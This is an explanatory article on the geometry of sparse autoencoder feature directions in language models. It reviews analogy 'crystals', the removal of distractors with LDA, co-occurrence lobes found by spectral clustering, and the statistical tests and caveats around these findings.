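# The geometry of sparse autoencoder features: analogies, clusters by domain and eigenvalue spectra

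## Sparse autoencoders and the directions they learn

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the language model as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a long dictionary. Each feature has a direction in the model's internal space, and many have a meaning that a person can name, such as Arabic script or the word "the" in mathematical prose. The geometry of SAE features is the study of how these directions lie relative to one another. Researchers ask, for example, whether the directions for countries and their capitals line up as the words do in an analogy, whether features about computer code sit close together, and whether the directions fill the space evenly or crowd into part of it. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the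 attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner workings.

### From activations to a dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For every token it computes a long list of numbers, the activation vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector. It computes a correction and adds it on. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, write the step as

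z(next layer) = z(this layer) + T(z(this layer)),

where z is the activation vector and T is the layer's computation. The running total is the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries, so each token's state at a given layer is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for every feature:

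fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a set of weights, cᵢ is an offset, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero. After training, nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token. The decoder then adds up the features that remain:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, scaled to length one, and b is a constant. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of this kind on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They used eight billion activation vectors and built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

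Training lowers a loss with two main parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty on active features)

The squared distance between x and x̂ measures the reconstruction error. The penalty rises as the code uses more of the dictionary, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Without the penalty, there would be no unique solution, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways. Bricken and colleagues penalised the sum of the strengths, which pushes every strength down, including those of features that should be strongly active. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, instead penalises the number of active features, and its encoder sets any strength below a threshold to zero.

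The angles between decoder directions arise indirectly, from the activations and from the pressure to use few features at a time, because neither version of the loss contains a term for these angles.

Every decoder direction has length one, so each is a point on a sphere, and together they form the SAE's point cloud. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero and a typical deviation of 1/√d, which for 2,304 dimensions is 1/48, or about 0.02. Even a cosine of 0.3 is therefore about fourteen times the typical deviation.

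*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) classes the residual stream among representations with no privileged axes. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model. Individual coordinates therefore carry no information on their own, and only relations between points can matter, such as their angles, differences and spread.

### Why the directions ought to spread out

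The design of the SAE rests on two assumptions. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed feature directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a weak form, which covers some features and has wide support, from a strong form, which covers all features and which they consider disproved. Features for the days of the week, which lie on a circle, are a well-known problem for the strong form. The second assumption, superposition, is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

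Superposition is possible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension d, even though only d directions can be mutually perpendicular. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to it appears slightly active too. This is called interference. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU can remove the faint false signals. Still, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the effects of interference on a model's weights a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a whole model rather than one output at a time.

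Elhage and colleagues worked out what superposition does to geometry in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input is a list of n artificial features. Each is zero with probability S, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

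Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that training gives to feature i. When five features of unequal importance share two dimensions, their directions depend on how often the features are zero. If the features are usually active, the two most important get perpendicular directions and the other three are not represented. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, four are represented, as two pairs of opposite directions. If each is zero 90% of the time, all five are represented, and their directions form a pentagon.

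A short calculation explains the pentagon. As features become very sparse, inputs with a single active feature matter most to the loss. Suppose only feature i is active, with value x, and for simplicity that all directions have length one and the offsets are zero. The output for any other feature j should be zero, but it is ReLU(x · Wᵢ·Wⱼ). Squaring these errors and adding them over all pairs gives an energy that depends only on the angles and falls as directions with positive cosines move apart. Negative cosines add no error, because ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, which is why opposite pairs are so common. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel one another settle on the surface of a sphere. In a larger experiment, with 400 features in 30 dimensions, training produced pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, many of them in mutually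 perpendicular subspaces.

All the features in that larger experiment are interchangeable, so swapping the labels of any two does not change the loss. The toy model therefore predicts that the directions of independent features with equal importance and sparsity spread out, with neighbors determined at random. If real features followed this pattern, the angle between a feature for Vienna and a feature for Bern would carry no information about either city.

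In a real SAE with 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, no arrangement can bring the root-mean-square cosine between directions below about 0.019. Directions picked at random reach about 0.021. Random directions are therefore spread almost as evenly as possible on average, and they make a reasonable null model, the arrangement to expect if the structure in question were absent.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that some of the structure behind this prediction seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to their setup. They also found different arrangements when features were correlated, as features in real text surely are. A departure from even spacing would therefore mean that something the uniform toy model leaves out affects the directions, but it would not refute superposition itself.

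### Neighbourhoods on the map

The first large dictionaries showed signs of such a departure. Bricken and colleagues plotted the 4,096 features of one SAE together with the 512 of a smaller one in two dimensions, using UMAP, a projection algorithm designed to keep near neighbours close. Templeton and colleagues drew similar maps in 2024 for features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that related features clustered together in both cases.

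Some families of related features appear when the dictionary grows. In the 512-feature SAE, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters and digits. In the 4,096-feature SAE, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. They call this feature splitting. The features don't form a strict tree, because features from one dictionary can both split and merge in the next.

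Such a map is good evidence about near neighbours. If features with similar meanings repeatedly appear side by side, and the algorithm was given only the directions, then closeness in the original space is related in some way to meaning. Much else on the map is unreliable. At most three points can be equally far from one another in a plane, compared with 2,305 in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Nearly perpendicular directions are all roughly the same distance apart, so the algorithm has to distort most of the distances. The gap between two clusters, their sizes and the empty areas around them may all be products of the flattening. The map also has no null model, and a reader who already knows the labels will find patterns easily.

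Numbers from the original space are safer, and some of them are also evidence against even spacing. Lee and colleagues use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to derive that h directions in d dimensions can be spaced so that no pair has a cosine above √(20 ln h / d). For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this bound is about 0.29. Published SAEs often exceed it, even though random directions would have a largest cosine of only about 0.12. The test is crude because it depends only on the closest pair, so two near-duplicate features are enough to fail it. It also doesn't measure whether close features have related meanings.

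### What superposition leaves out

Li and colleagues mention several writers who suspected by 2024 that SAE directions have important structure that the standard account leaves out. The case for this view starts with a thought experiment about what we would understand if SAEs worked perfectly, with exact reconstructions and a clear English description for every feature. An engineer receives the descriptions and a record of when and how strongly each feature fires, and uses them to build a copy of the activation space. She doesn't know the features' directions, so she picks random, nearly perpendicular ones.

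The copy loses the circle on which the original's weekday features lie in order, and a map of its features is a scatter without the original's neighbourhoods. If superposition is a complete explanation, neither loss matters. Handing over the decoder matrix would repair the copy, but for an SAE of the size above the matrix contains about 38 million numbers, and nobody knows how to read them. The argument's conclusion is that the positions of the features hold information that a list of features and their activations does not explain.

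The cosines between all pairs of directions determine the whole point cloud, apart from an overall rotation. A defender of superposition can therefore reasonably reply that the circle and the neighbourhoods just show correlations between features, which the theory never ruled out.

The reply is mathematically correct, but its strength depends on what "correlations" means. If it means the cosines, anyone who gives it concedes most of the argument, because the simple theory treated those cosines as leftover interference, and a full table of them describes the same geometry. The reply is much more interesting if it means how often features fire together, because researchers can count that in ordinary text without looking at the directions, then check how much of the geometry the counts predict.

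The original argument also has a gap, because the model may not use the structure found in the directions. In any space where distance follows meaning, sentences about blue boats will lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. The clusters are real, but they may only reflect similarities in the world and play no separate part in the model's computation. Maps of the directions cannot show whether the model uses the clusters, so an experiment would have to move the directions and measure whether the model's predictions get worse.

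### A study at three scales

Li and colleagues, a group centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to measure the geometry of SAE features rather than rely on impressions from maps. They used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features each, roughly seven for every dimension of the residual stream. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the model, so layers can be compared. For the middle of the network, they relied mainly on a layer 12 SAE in which an average of 41 features (0.25%) are active per token.

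They looked at the point cloud at three scales, which they named atom, brain and galaxy as "playful analogies". At the atom scale they searched for sets of four points that form a parallelogram or a trapezoid, as man, woman, king and queen would if the step from male to female were always the same vector. At the brain scale they asked whether large groups of features that fire in the same stretches of text also lie in the same region, and they compared the result with random directions and shuffled labels. At the galaxy scale they compared the whole cloud with a null model, an isotropic Gaussian, which is a random cloud with equal spread in every direction.

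They report structure at all three scales, and they say plainly that they have not explained why it forms.

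## Analogies as parallelograms between features

The smallest structure that Li and colleagues looked for links two pairs of concepts. The idea comes from word embeddings such as Word2vec and GloVe, older techniques that give every word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". If SAE decoder directions behave the same way, adding the difference between male and female could lead from one feature to its partner.

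### Parallelograms and trapezoids

Four points a, b, c and d form a parallelogram if

b − a ≈ d − c

so that the two differences agree in both direction and length. In the usual example, a is man, b is woman, c is king and d is queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), a theoretical work, builds the ideal case from two coordinates, one for royalty and one for gender. Man is (−1, −1), woman is (−1, 1), king is (1, −1) and queen is (1, 1). Both woman − man and queen − king equal (0, 2). The other two sides match as well, because king − man and queen − woman both equal (2, 0), so a parallelogram contains two relations at once.

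A trapezoid needs only one pair of parallel sides:

b − a ∝ d − c

Li and colleagues illustrate a trapezoid with Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern. The step from country to capital has the same direction in both pairs but may differ in length, and the step from Austria to Switzerland need not match the step from Vienna to Bern.

Li and colleagues call both shapes crystals and use the term "function vector" for the difference b − a. The term comes from experiments by other groups, including Todd and colleagues in 2023, who made a model carry out a task by adding a vector to its hidden states. Li and colleagues use it more loosely, for any difference that corresponds to a relation. They measured the directions of these differences but don't report adding any of them to the model.

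### The search through the dictionary

Li and colleagues first compute the difference between every two decoder directions, about 134 million pairs for 16,384 features. They then group the differences with K-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves every centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. If the step from country to capital has a single direction, all its instances should land in one cluster, and the four features in any two of them should form the corners of a crystal.

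Two pairs of features form a parallelogram if their differences match in both length and direction, and a trapezoid if the differences match only in direction. Scaling every difference to length one before comparing them therefore tests for trapezoids, because it removes the information about length. This scaling changes little for decoder directions, because nearly all of their differences already have similar lengths. Two directions of length one with cosine s are √(2 − 2s) apart, which is 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 1.18 if their cosine is 0.3.

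The outcome was "mostly noise", in the words of Li and colleagues, who give no counts or scores for this search.

The method itself predictably produces some of that noise. K-means always returns the requested number of clusters, even when the data have none. Differences that share an endpoint also resemble one another, regardless of what the features mean. If a, b and c are mutually perpendicular, the cosine between b − a and c − a is exactly 0.5. Each feature is an endpoint of 16,383 differences, but the country–capital relation could supply only about 200, even if every country and capital had its own feature. K-means is therefore likely to group differences by the feature they share rather than by a relation, unless the relation is strong.

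The near-perpendicular layout of the dictionary is a further obstacle, and a little algebra shows how large it is. Suppose that each country has cosine p with its own capital and cosine r with the other country's capital. Suppose also that the two countries have cosine q with each other, and that the two capitals do too. Then

cosine between (b − a) and (d − c) = (q − r) / (1 − p)

For the two differences to be exactly parallel, p + q must equal 1 + r. Unless r is negative, p and q must then average at least 0.5, which is a very high cosine in so many dimensions. With more ordinary values for related features, say p = q = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the cosine between the differences is 0.29, or an angle of about 73 degrees. The four points would not look like a trapezoid, but a cosine of 0.29 is still far above the typical deviation for unrelated differences. A search for clear crystals can therefore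 miss a relation that a test on a known list of countries and capitals would easily detect.

### Word length as a distractor

Li and colleagues examined the model's own activations to find the cause of the noise. They chose the earliest layers, where many SAE features correspond to single tokens and the decoder directions often lie close to those tokens' activations. They took word pairs from lists that Todd and colleagues had published, sorted by relation, and computed the difference between the two activations for each pair.

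The activations did not form clean crystals either, since most candidate sets of four words were far from any parallelogram or trapezoid. The same is true of word embeddings, where several earlier papers had pointed out that even man, woman, king and queen make a poor parallelogram. The result of king − man + woman lands near "queen", but the opposite sides of the shape don't match well.

To find out why the sides didn't match, Li and colleagues computed the principal components of the differences, the first of which is the direction along which the differences vary most. In layer 0, this component mostly tracks the difference in length between the last tokens of the two words. Length has nothing to do with the relation between a country and its capital, so they call it a distractor. They also found other distractors, which they could not always connect to a clear property of the words.

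A toy example shows how word length can distort a parallelogram. Each word has three coordinates: whether it is a capital, whether it is Swiss, and its length at half a unit per letter.

| Word | Capital | Swiss | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Vienna | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Bern | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The first two coordinates form a perfect square. But Vienna is one letter shorter than Austria, while Bern is seven letters shorter than Switzerland. The differences are therefore

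Vienna − Austria = (1, 0, −0.5)

Bern − Switzerland = (1, 0, −3.5)

The dot product of the two differences is 1 + 1.75 = 2.75 and their lengths are about 1.12 and 3.64, so their cosine is 2.75 / (1.12 × 3.64), or about 0.68. The angle between them is therefore about 47 degrees, although they should be parallel. Without the third coordinate, which is irrelevant to the relation, both differences become (1, 0) and their cosine is 1.

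### Removing distractors with linear discriminant analysis

In real activations, nobody knows in advance which directions to delete, so Li and colleagues chose them with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). This standard statistical method takes points labeled by group and looks for directions along which each group is compact and the groups are far apart. Here the points are the difference vectors and the groups are the relations.

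Write δ for a difference vector, μᵣ for the average difference in relation r, μ for the average over all relations and nᵣ for the number of word pairs in relation r. LDA uses two matrices:

B = Σᵣ nᵣ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ

W = Σᵣ Σ (δ − μᵣ)(δ − μᵣ)ᵀ

The inner sum in W runs over the word pairs of relation r. B describes how the relations differ from one another, and W describes how much the word pairs vary within a relation. For any direction v, the ratio

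vᵀBv / vᵀWv

compares signal with noise. LDA keeps the directions with the highest ratios and projects the data onto them. With k relations, at most k − 1 directions have a ratio above zero. In the toy example, the two country–capital differences agree exactly in the first coordinate and are 3 units apart in the third. The third coordinate therefore adds a great deal to W, and LDA gives it little weight.

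After the projection, the differences for each relation formed tighter clusters, and the points for Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern came much closer to forming a trapezoid. Li and colleagues call the improvement dramatic. They also compared layers using a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly clusters separate.

However, LDA removes whatever varies within a relation, whether or not it is meaningful. Adding "s" to form an English plural changes word length consistently, so length helps to separate that relation from the others and LDA may keep it. The share of a country's population that lives in its capital is meaningful but varies from country to country, so LDA will tend to discard it. A "distractor" is therefore information that is irrelevant to the chosen set of relations, but it may still be meaningful.

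### From activations to features

The improved crystals are made of activations. Li and colleagues do not report repeating the search over decoder directions with the distractors removed, yet their conclusion attributes the crystals to "SAE point clouds". They extend the result to SAE features because early features lie close to single-token activations. This extension is a reasonable hypothesis for layers 0 and 1, but in general activations can form perfect parallelograms while the SAE's directions form none.

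Suppose a dictionary has four mutually perpendicular features: male, female, royal and commoner. The activations are then sums of two features each:

man = male + commoner

woman = female + commoner

king = male + royal

queen = female + royal

Woman − man and queen − king both equal female − male, so the four activations are the corners of an exact parallelogram. The four decoder directions are as far from a parallelogram as the simple theory of superposition predicts. An SAE that splits concepts into shared parts would produce this arrangement, in which the activations form parallelograms because the dictionary has separate entries for the parts. The decoder directions could form the same parallelogram only if the dictionary had a separate feature for each of the four words.

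Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give evidence that activations are built from parts in roughly this way. They model a sentence's activation as a sum with one term for each word in its grammatical position. Replacing "actor" with "chef" as the subject changes only one term, so the difference between the two activations should be the same for any verb and object. They tested this with 77 occupations and five verbs, in sentences where a subject will do something to an object. In ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the differences for matching substitutions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. In small networks they trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers, the predicted fourth point of the parallelogram was closest to the correct sequence 99.2% of the time.

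These analogies are much cleaner than Austria and Vienna, but they are also easier because the same two words change places in both sentences. A model can pass this test without having a common step from countries to their capitals.

### Labels and the risk of a free fit

The other weakness is that LDA uses the relation labels to choose the projection, and Li and colleagues then judge the projection by how well it separates those same relations.

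If there are at most d + 1 points in d dimensions, and they don't all lie in a smaller flat subspace, then for any grouping of the points, some projection collapses each group to its own single spot. For example, if three points on a sheet of paper are not on one line, viewing the sheet edge-on along the line through any two of them makes those two coincide while the third stands apart. Since this works for every pair, the tight group is not evidence of any structure in the points. Similarly, if 500 random vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B are given ten labels at random, some projection turns them into ten perfect clusters, and unrestricted LDA will find it.

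The effect weakens gradually as the number of points grows beyond the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues do not give the number of word pairs behind their figure, so readers cannot judge how much of the improvement comes from this effect. The word-length finding is less vulnerable to it because principal component analysis uses no labels.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues re-examined claims that related concepts in language models occupy perpendicular directions and that categories form polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles. They got similar results from a random control and concluded that the patterns appear nearly everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

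Li and colleagues do not describe a held-out test, which would largely settle the matter. Such a test would fit the projection on some word pairs and then measure how parallel the differences are for other word pairs. No word should appear in both sets, which is easy to get wrong. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which adapts the classic analogy test to activations, reports that a widely used set of analogy questions from Google has 19,544 questions but only 573 different word pairs. A random split of the questions would therefore put nearly every pair in both sets.

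Holding out entire relations would be a harder test. Li and colleagues describe word length and similar properties as *global* distractors. If that is right, the directions identified as noise from countries and capitals, or from verbs and their past tenses, should also blur relations that were not in the fit, and removing them should sharpen those relations too. This test should remove only the noisy directions and keep the rest, because LDA keeps only a few directions that separate the relations in the fit, and these may not include the direction of a new relation.

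The same procedure should also be run on shuffled labels to show how much improvement occurs by chance. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) describes two suitable scores. The simpler one predicts the fourth point as c + (b − a) and checks which candidate is nearest. The other replaces b − a with its average over many pairs, which partly cancels the quirks of single words. The three input words should stay among the candidates, as they do in Zhang and McCoy's test, because when b − a is short, the point nearest the prediction is often c itself. Many older analogy scores excluded the input words, which hid this kind of failure.

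This would still only test activations, so any conclusion about the SAE would require repeating the test with decoder directions, starting from a list of features that stand for the right words.

### Opposites, parts and missing corners

Opposites offer a simpler check on SAE directions because they need only two features. In one informal study of the Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 10 and 20, researchers chose 20 pairs of features with opposite labels, such as happy and sad, and found that their average cosine was about the same as that of 20 random pairs. The researchers then searched the whole dictionary for the most closely aligned and most opposed pairs of directions, and the labels in these pairs rarely had much in common. At layer 10, for example, a feature for "Great" in titles and phrases had a cosine of −0.99 with one for questions about measurements and conversions. An exception at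 layer 20 was an aligned pair of features for the word "the", with a cosine of 0.83.

This is evidence against the idea that opposite meanings have opposite directions. It has less bearing on analogies, because p in the formula above is the cosine between happy and sad, and a p near zero doesn't determine whether happy − sad is parallel to, for example, proud − ashamed. That depends on q and r, which the study did not measure. The labels are also short automatic summaries, so some of the strange pairs may be related in ways their labels don't capture.

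The same researchers did test a difference between two features on the model itself. They added the direction for sad and subtracted the direction for happy while the model answered "How are you?". An automatic judge rated 14 of 20 replies as sadder, compared with 8 of 20 when they added only the sad direction. Subtracting the happy direction may therefore strengthen the effect, but with 20 replies in each condition the gap could easily be chance.

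Another approach looks directly for the parts that features share, rather than for parallelograms. Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2024 that SAE features are combinations of more basic ones, and used meta-SAEs to find them. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It writes each direction as a sum of a few entries from a second dictionary. Suppose, for example, that the direction for Vienna splits into "Austria" and "capital city", the direction for Bern into "Switzerland" and "capital city", and the direction for each country into its name and "country". Subtracting each country's direction from its capital's then gives "capital city" minus "country" in both cases, so the four features form a parallelogram.

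Searching for shared parts has some advantages over searching for similar differences. A meta-SAE can represent word length as a separate part, so it need not distort the others, and two capitals can share a part even if the dictionary has no feature for either country. Li and colleagues consider their crystals related to this idea. However, the objection to K-means also applies to meta-SAEs, because a meta-SAE will express any set of directions through a limited number of parts. Its parts are meaningful only if they describe the real dictionary better than parts learned from random directions describe those random directions.

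A search for parallelograms can fail because the SAE lacks a feature for one of the four corners. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares SAEs of different sizes for GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 have no close match in another with 768, and the smaller SAE reconstructs activations less well where those features fire. Whether Bern has a feature may therefore depend on the size of the dictionary. Feature splitting can also give Switzerland several features, which leaves the search with several candidates for one corner and no rule for choosing between them.

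### Relations without a common direction

Crystals also require a relation to have the same direction wherever it occurs. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They compared a set of 18 words for forms of water, from ice to steam, with a set of temperatures in degrees. Each concept's vector was the average activation over texts that express it, minus the average over texts that do not. Within each set, they subtracted the vectors of colder concepts from those of warmer ones, for example icy water from boiling water and, correspondingly, 1 °C from 100 °C.

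If "warmer" corresponded to adding a fixed vector, matching differences would be parallel. At layer 10 their average cosine was 0.07, so a search for trapezoids would have found none. Even within one set, the differences were only weakly aligned, with average cosines of 0.16 for water and 0.24 for degrees Celsius.

Cowley and colleagues then compared the pattern of differences between water words with the pattern of matching differences in degrees. They measured how similar each of the 49 differences in each set is to every other, and the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62. When they shuffled which word went with which temperature, the correlation averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 only 5% of the time. The shuffled average is well above zero because differences that share an endpoint are similar in any arrangement, an effect that also clutters a K-means search. The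 method doesn't fit a projection, so it avoids the artificial separation that LDA can produce. However, seven of the 18 water terms, such as "boiling water", explicitly name a temperature.

The two sets therefore have partly the same internal shape but point in almost unrelated directions. The SAE does not make this relation easier to find either. When Cowley and colleagues ran the same texts through Gemma Scope, the top 20 features for boiling water did not overlap with the top 20 for 100 °C.

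## Features that fire together and lie together

Analogies involve only four features at a time, but Li and colleagues also looked for order among thousands. They grouped features that tend to fire in the same passages, then checked whether the features in each group also have similar directions.

In brains, neurons with related jobs often lie near one another. Broca's area takes part in speech production, for instance, and the auditory cortex processes sound. Li and colleagues apply this idea to SAE features, using the angle between feature directions in place of distance. They group features that tend to fire together into "lobes" without using any information about directions, since otherwise the groups would match the geometry automatically. Comparing the lobes with the geometry measures how well shared activity predicts the directions, so it is relevant to the defence of superposition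 that attributes the geometry to correlations between features.

### Counting shared activity

Li and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public collection of text that includes code, chat logs and scientific papers. They recorded which features of the layer 12 SAE fired on each token. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document and cut them into blocks of 256, which gave up to 200,000 blocks. They counted a feature as firing if its strength exceeded 1, and two features as co-occurring if both fired somewhere in the same block.

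The blocks matter because features related to the same subject often fire on different tokens. A feature for closing brackets and one for the keyword "return" may never fire on the same token, yet both fire throughout a computer program. Counting by block picks up this connection, which counting by token would miss.

Long blocks also make unrelated features co-occur. An average feature is active on 0.25% of tokens. If those tokens were scattered evenly through the corpus, the feature would appear in about 47% of blocks, and two unrelated features this common would co-occur in 22% of them. Real features come in bursts and the threshold of 1 removes weak activity, so the true figures are lower, but raw co-occurrence counts are still hard to interpret without a correction for chance.

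The best block length depends on the purpose. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) records which features are present in each sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter of a textbook. As the units get longer, they favour features that belong to one subject over features that belong to one statement. Blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four per document, tend to favour features related to the document's subject or type.

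### Five measures of affinity

The next step turns the counts into an affinity, a single number for how strongly two features belong together. Write N for the number of blocks, nᵢ and nⱼ for the numbers in which features i and j fire, and nᵢⱼ for the number in which both fire. Li and colleagues tried five measures:

simple matching = (blocks with both + blocks with neither) / N

Jaccard = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ)

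Dice = 2nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ)

overlap = nᵢⱼ / (the smaller of nᵢ and nⱼ)

phi = (N·nᵢⱼ − nᵢ·nⱼ) / √(nᵢ (N − nᵢ) nⱼ (N − nⱼ))

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. The invented pairs below, each counted over 1,000 blocks, show how much the measures can differ.

| Pair | i fires | j fires | Both fire | Simple matching | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
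| A | 100 | 80 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| C | 900 | 900 | 810 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 900 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The features in pair A have a real connection. They fire together in 60 blocks, compared with the 100 × 80 / 1,000 = 8 expected by chance. The features in pair B never fire together, but simple matching scores them higher than pair A because it counts the 960 blocks in which neither fires as agreement. Pair C consists of two common features that fire together exactly as often as expected by chance. Jaccard, Dice and overlap are all above 0.8 for this pair, although phi is zero. In pair D, the overlap coefficient reaches its maximum because a rare feature happens to fire only where a very common one does.

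Phi handles all four pairs sensibly because its numerator is zero when two features fire together in as many blocks as expected by chance. But it has its own bias toward links between features of similar frequency, because it can approach 1 only if both features fire in about the same number of blocks.

### Cutting the network into lobes

The affinities form a table with a row and a column for every feature. This table describes a network in which each feature is a node and each affinity is the strength of a link. Li and colleagues divided the network with spectral clustering, a method for finding k groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

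Finding the best division exactly would take far too long, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem. Let A be the table of affinities and D the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row. The method computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

and takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each feature has one entry in each eigenvector, and these k entries become its new coordinates. Features with strong links to one another get similar coordinates, and K-means then sorts them into k groups.

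A network of four features, two about code and two about dialogue, shows why this works. The link within each pair has strength 0.6, and every link across the pairs has strength 0.05. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, 0, is (1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't separate the features. The next is (1, 1, −1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.29, and its signs divide code from dialogue. The other two eigenvalues are both 1.86. The jump from 0.29 to 1.86 indicates that the network has two natural groups.

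The usual derivation assumes that affinities are never negative, but phi can be negative. Li and colleagues used the default settings of a standard software library and mention no adjustment for negative values, so it is unclear how much these values affect the lobes.

### What the lobes contain

Clustering by phi into two lobes divides the dictionary into roughly equal parts, one active mainly in code and mathematics and the other in English prose. With three lobes, the code and mathematics part stays largely intact, while the English part splits into one lobe for short messages and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and another for scientific papers.

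Li and colleagues named the lobes by the types of document that activated them, rather than by reading descriptions of their features. They ran 10,000 documents from The Pile through the model and found, for each block of 256 tokens, the lobe with the highest proportion of its features firing. Comparing proportions keeps a large lobe from ranking first just because it has more features. Every document in The Pile is labeled with its source, so they could count how often each lobe ranked first in each type of document.

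This procedure assigns the whole block to the lobe with the highest percentage of its features firing, even if the margin is only 6.1% to 6.0%. The name "code and mathematics lobe" therefore means that this lobe has the highest percentage on code and mathematics documents. Many of its features may also fire in ordinary prose, and some may have nothing to do with code.

The division also depends on the corpus. The Pile mixes very different kinds of document, and the blocks come from 50,000 separate documents, so document type is likely to dominate the correlations. The same SAE would probably yield different lobes on a corpus of only novels. On The Pile, Li and colleagues found the code and mathematics lobe whichever of the five affinity measures they used.

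### From lobes to directions

Nothing so far involves the geometry. To bring it in, Li and colleagues ran spectral clustering a second time, with the cosine similarity between decoder directions as the affinity. Every feature then had two labels, one from shared activity and one from direction, and they measured the agreement between the labels by their mutual information:

I = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

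Here p(a, b) is the share of features with activity label a and direction label b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares with each label. If the labels are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b) and I is zero. In a finite sample, even unrelated labels agree slightly by chance. The adjusted mutual information subtracts the amount expected by chance and rescales the rest, so it averages 0 for unrelated labels and equals 1 for identical groupings.

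The other test predicts a feature's lobe from its direction. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the direction's coordinates into a probability for each lobe. They fitted the weights on 80% of the features and tested them on the other 20%. Because the lobes can differ in size, they report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each lobe. With two lobes, random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

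Li and colleagues compared the mutual information with a null model in which they randomly shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. For the logistic regression, they replaced the decoder directions with random unit vectors and refitted the classifier. The real score was 74 standard deviations above those from the random vectors.

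The researchers also found each feature's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and computed the phi coefficient for each pair. Near neighbours had higher phi coefficients than random pairs, clearly at layer 12 and less so at layer 0. The link between firing together and pointing the same way therefore holds for near neighbours as well as between whole lobes.

### How strong the link is

The effect behind the result of 954 standard deviations is modest. Li and colleagues plot the scores without giving exact values, but the scale for adjusted mutual information ends near 0.06, out of a possible 1. The scale for balanced accuracy runs from 0.5 to about 0.8, and its starting point suggests that the balanced accuracy scores are for the two-lobe partition.

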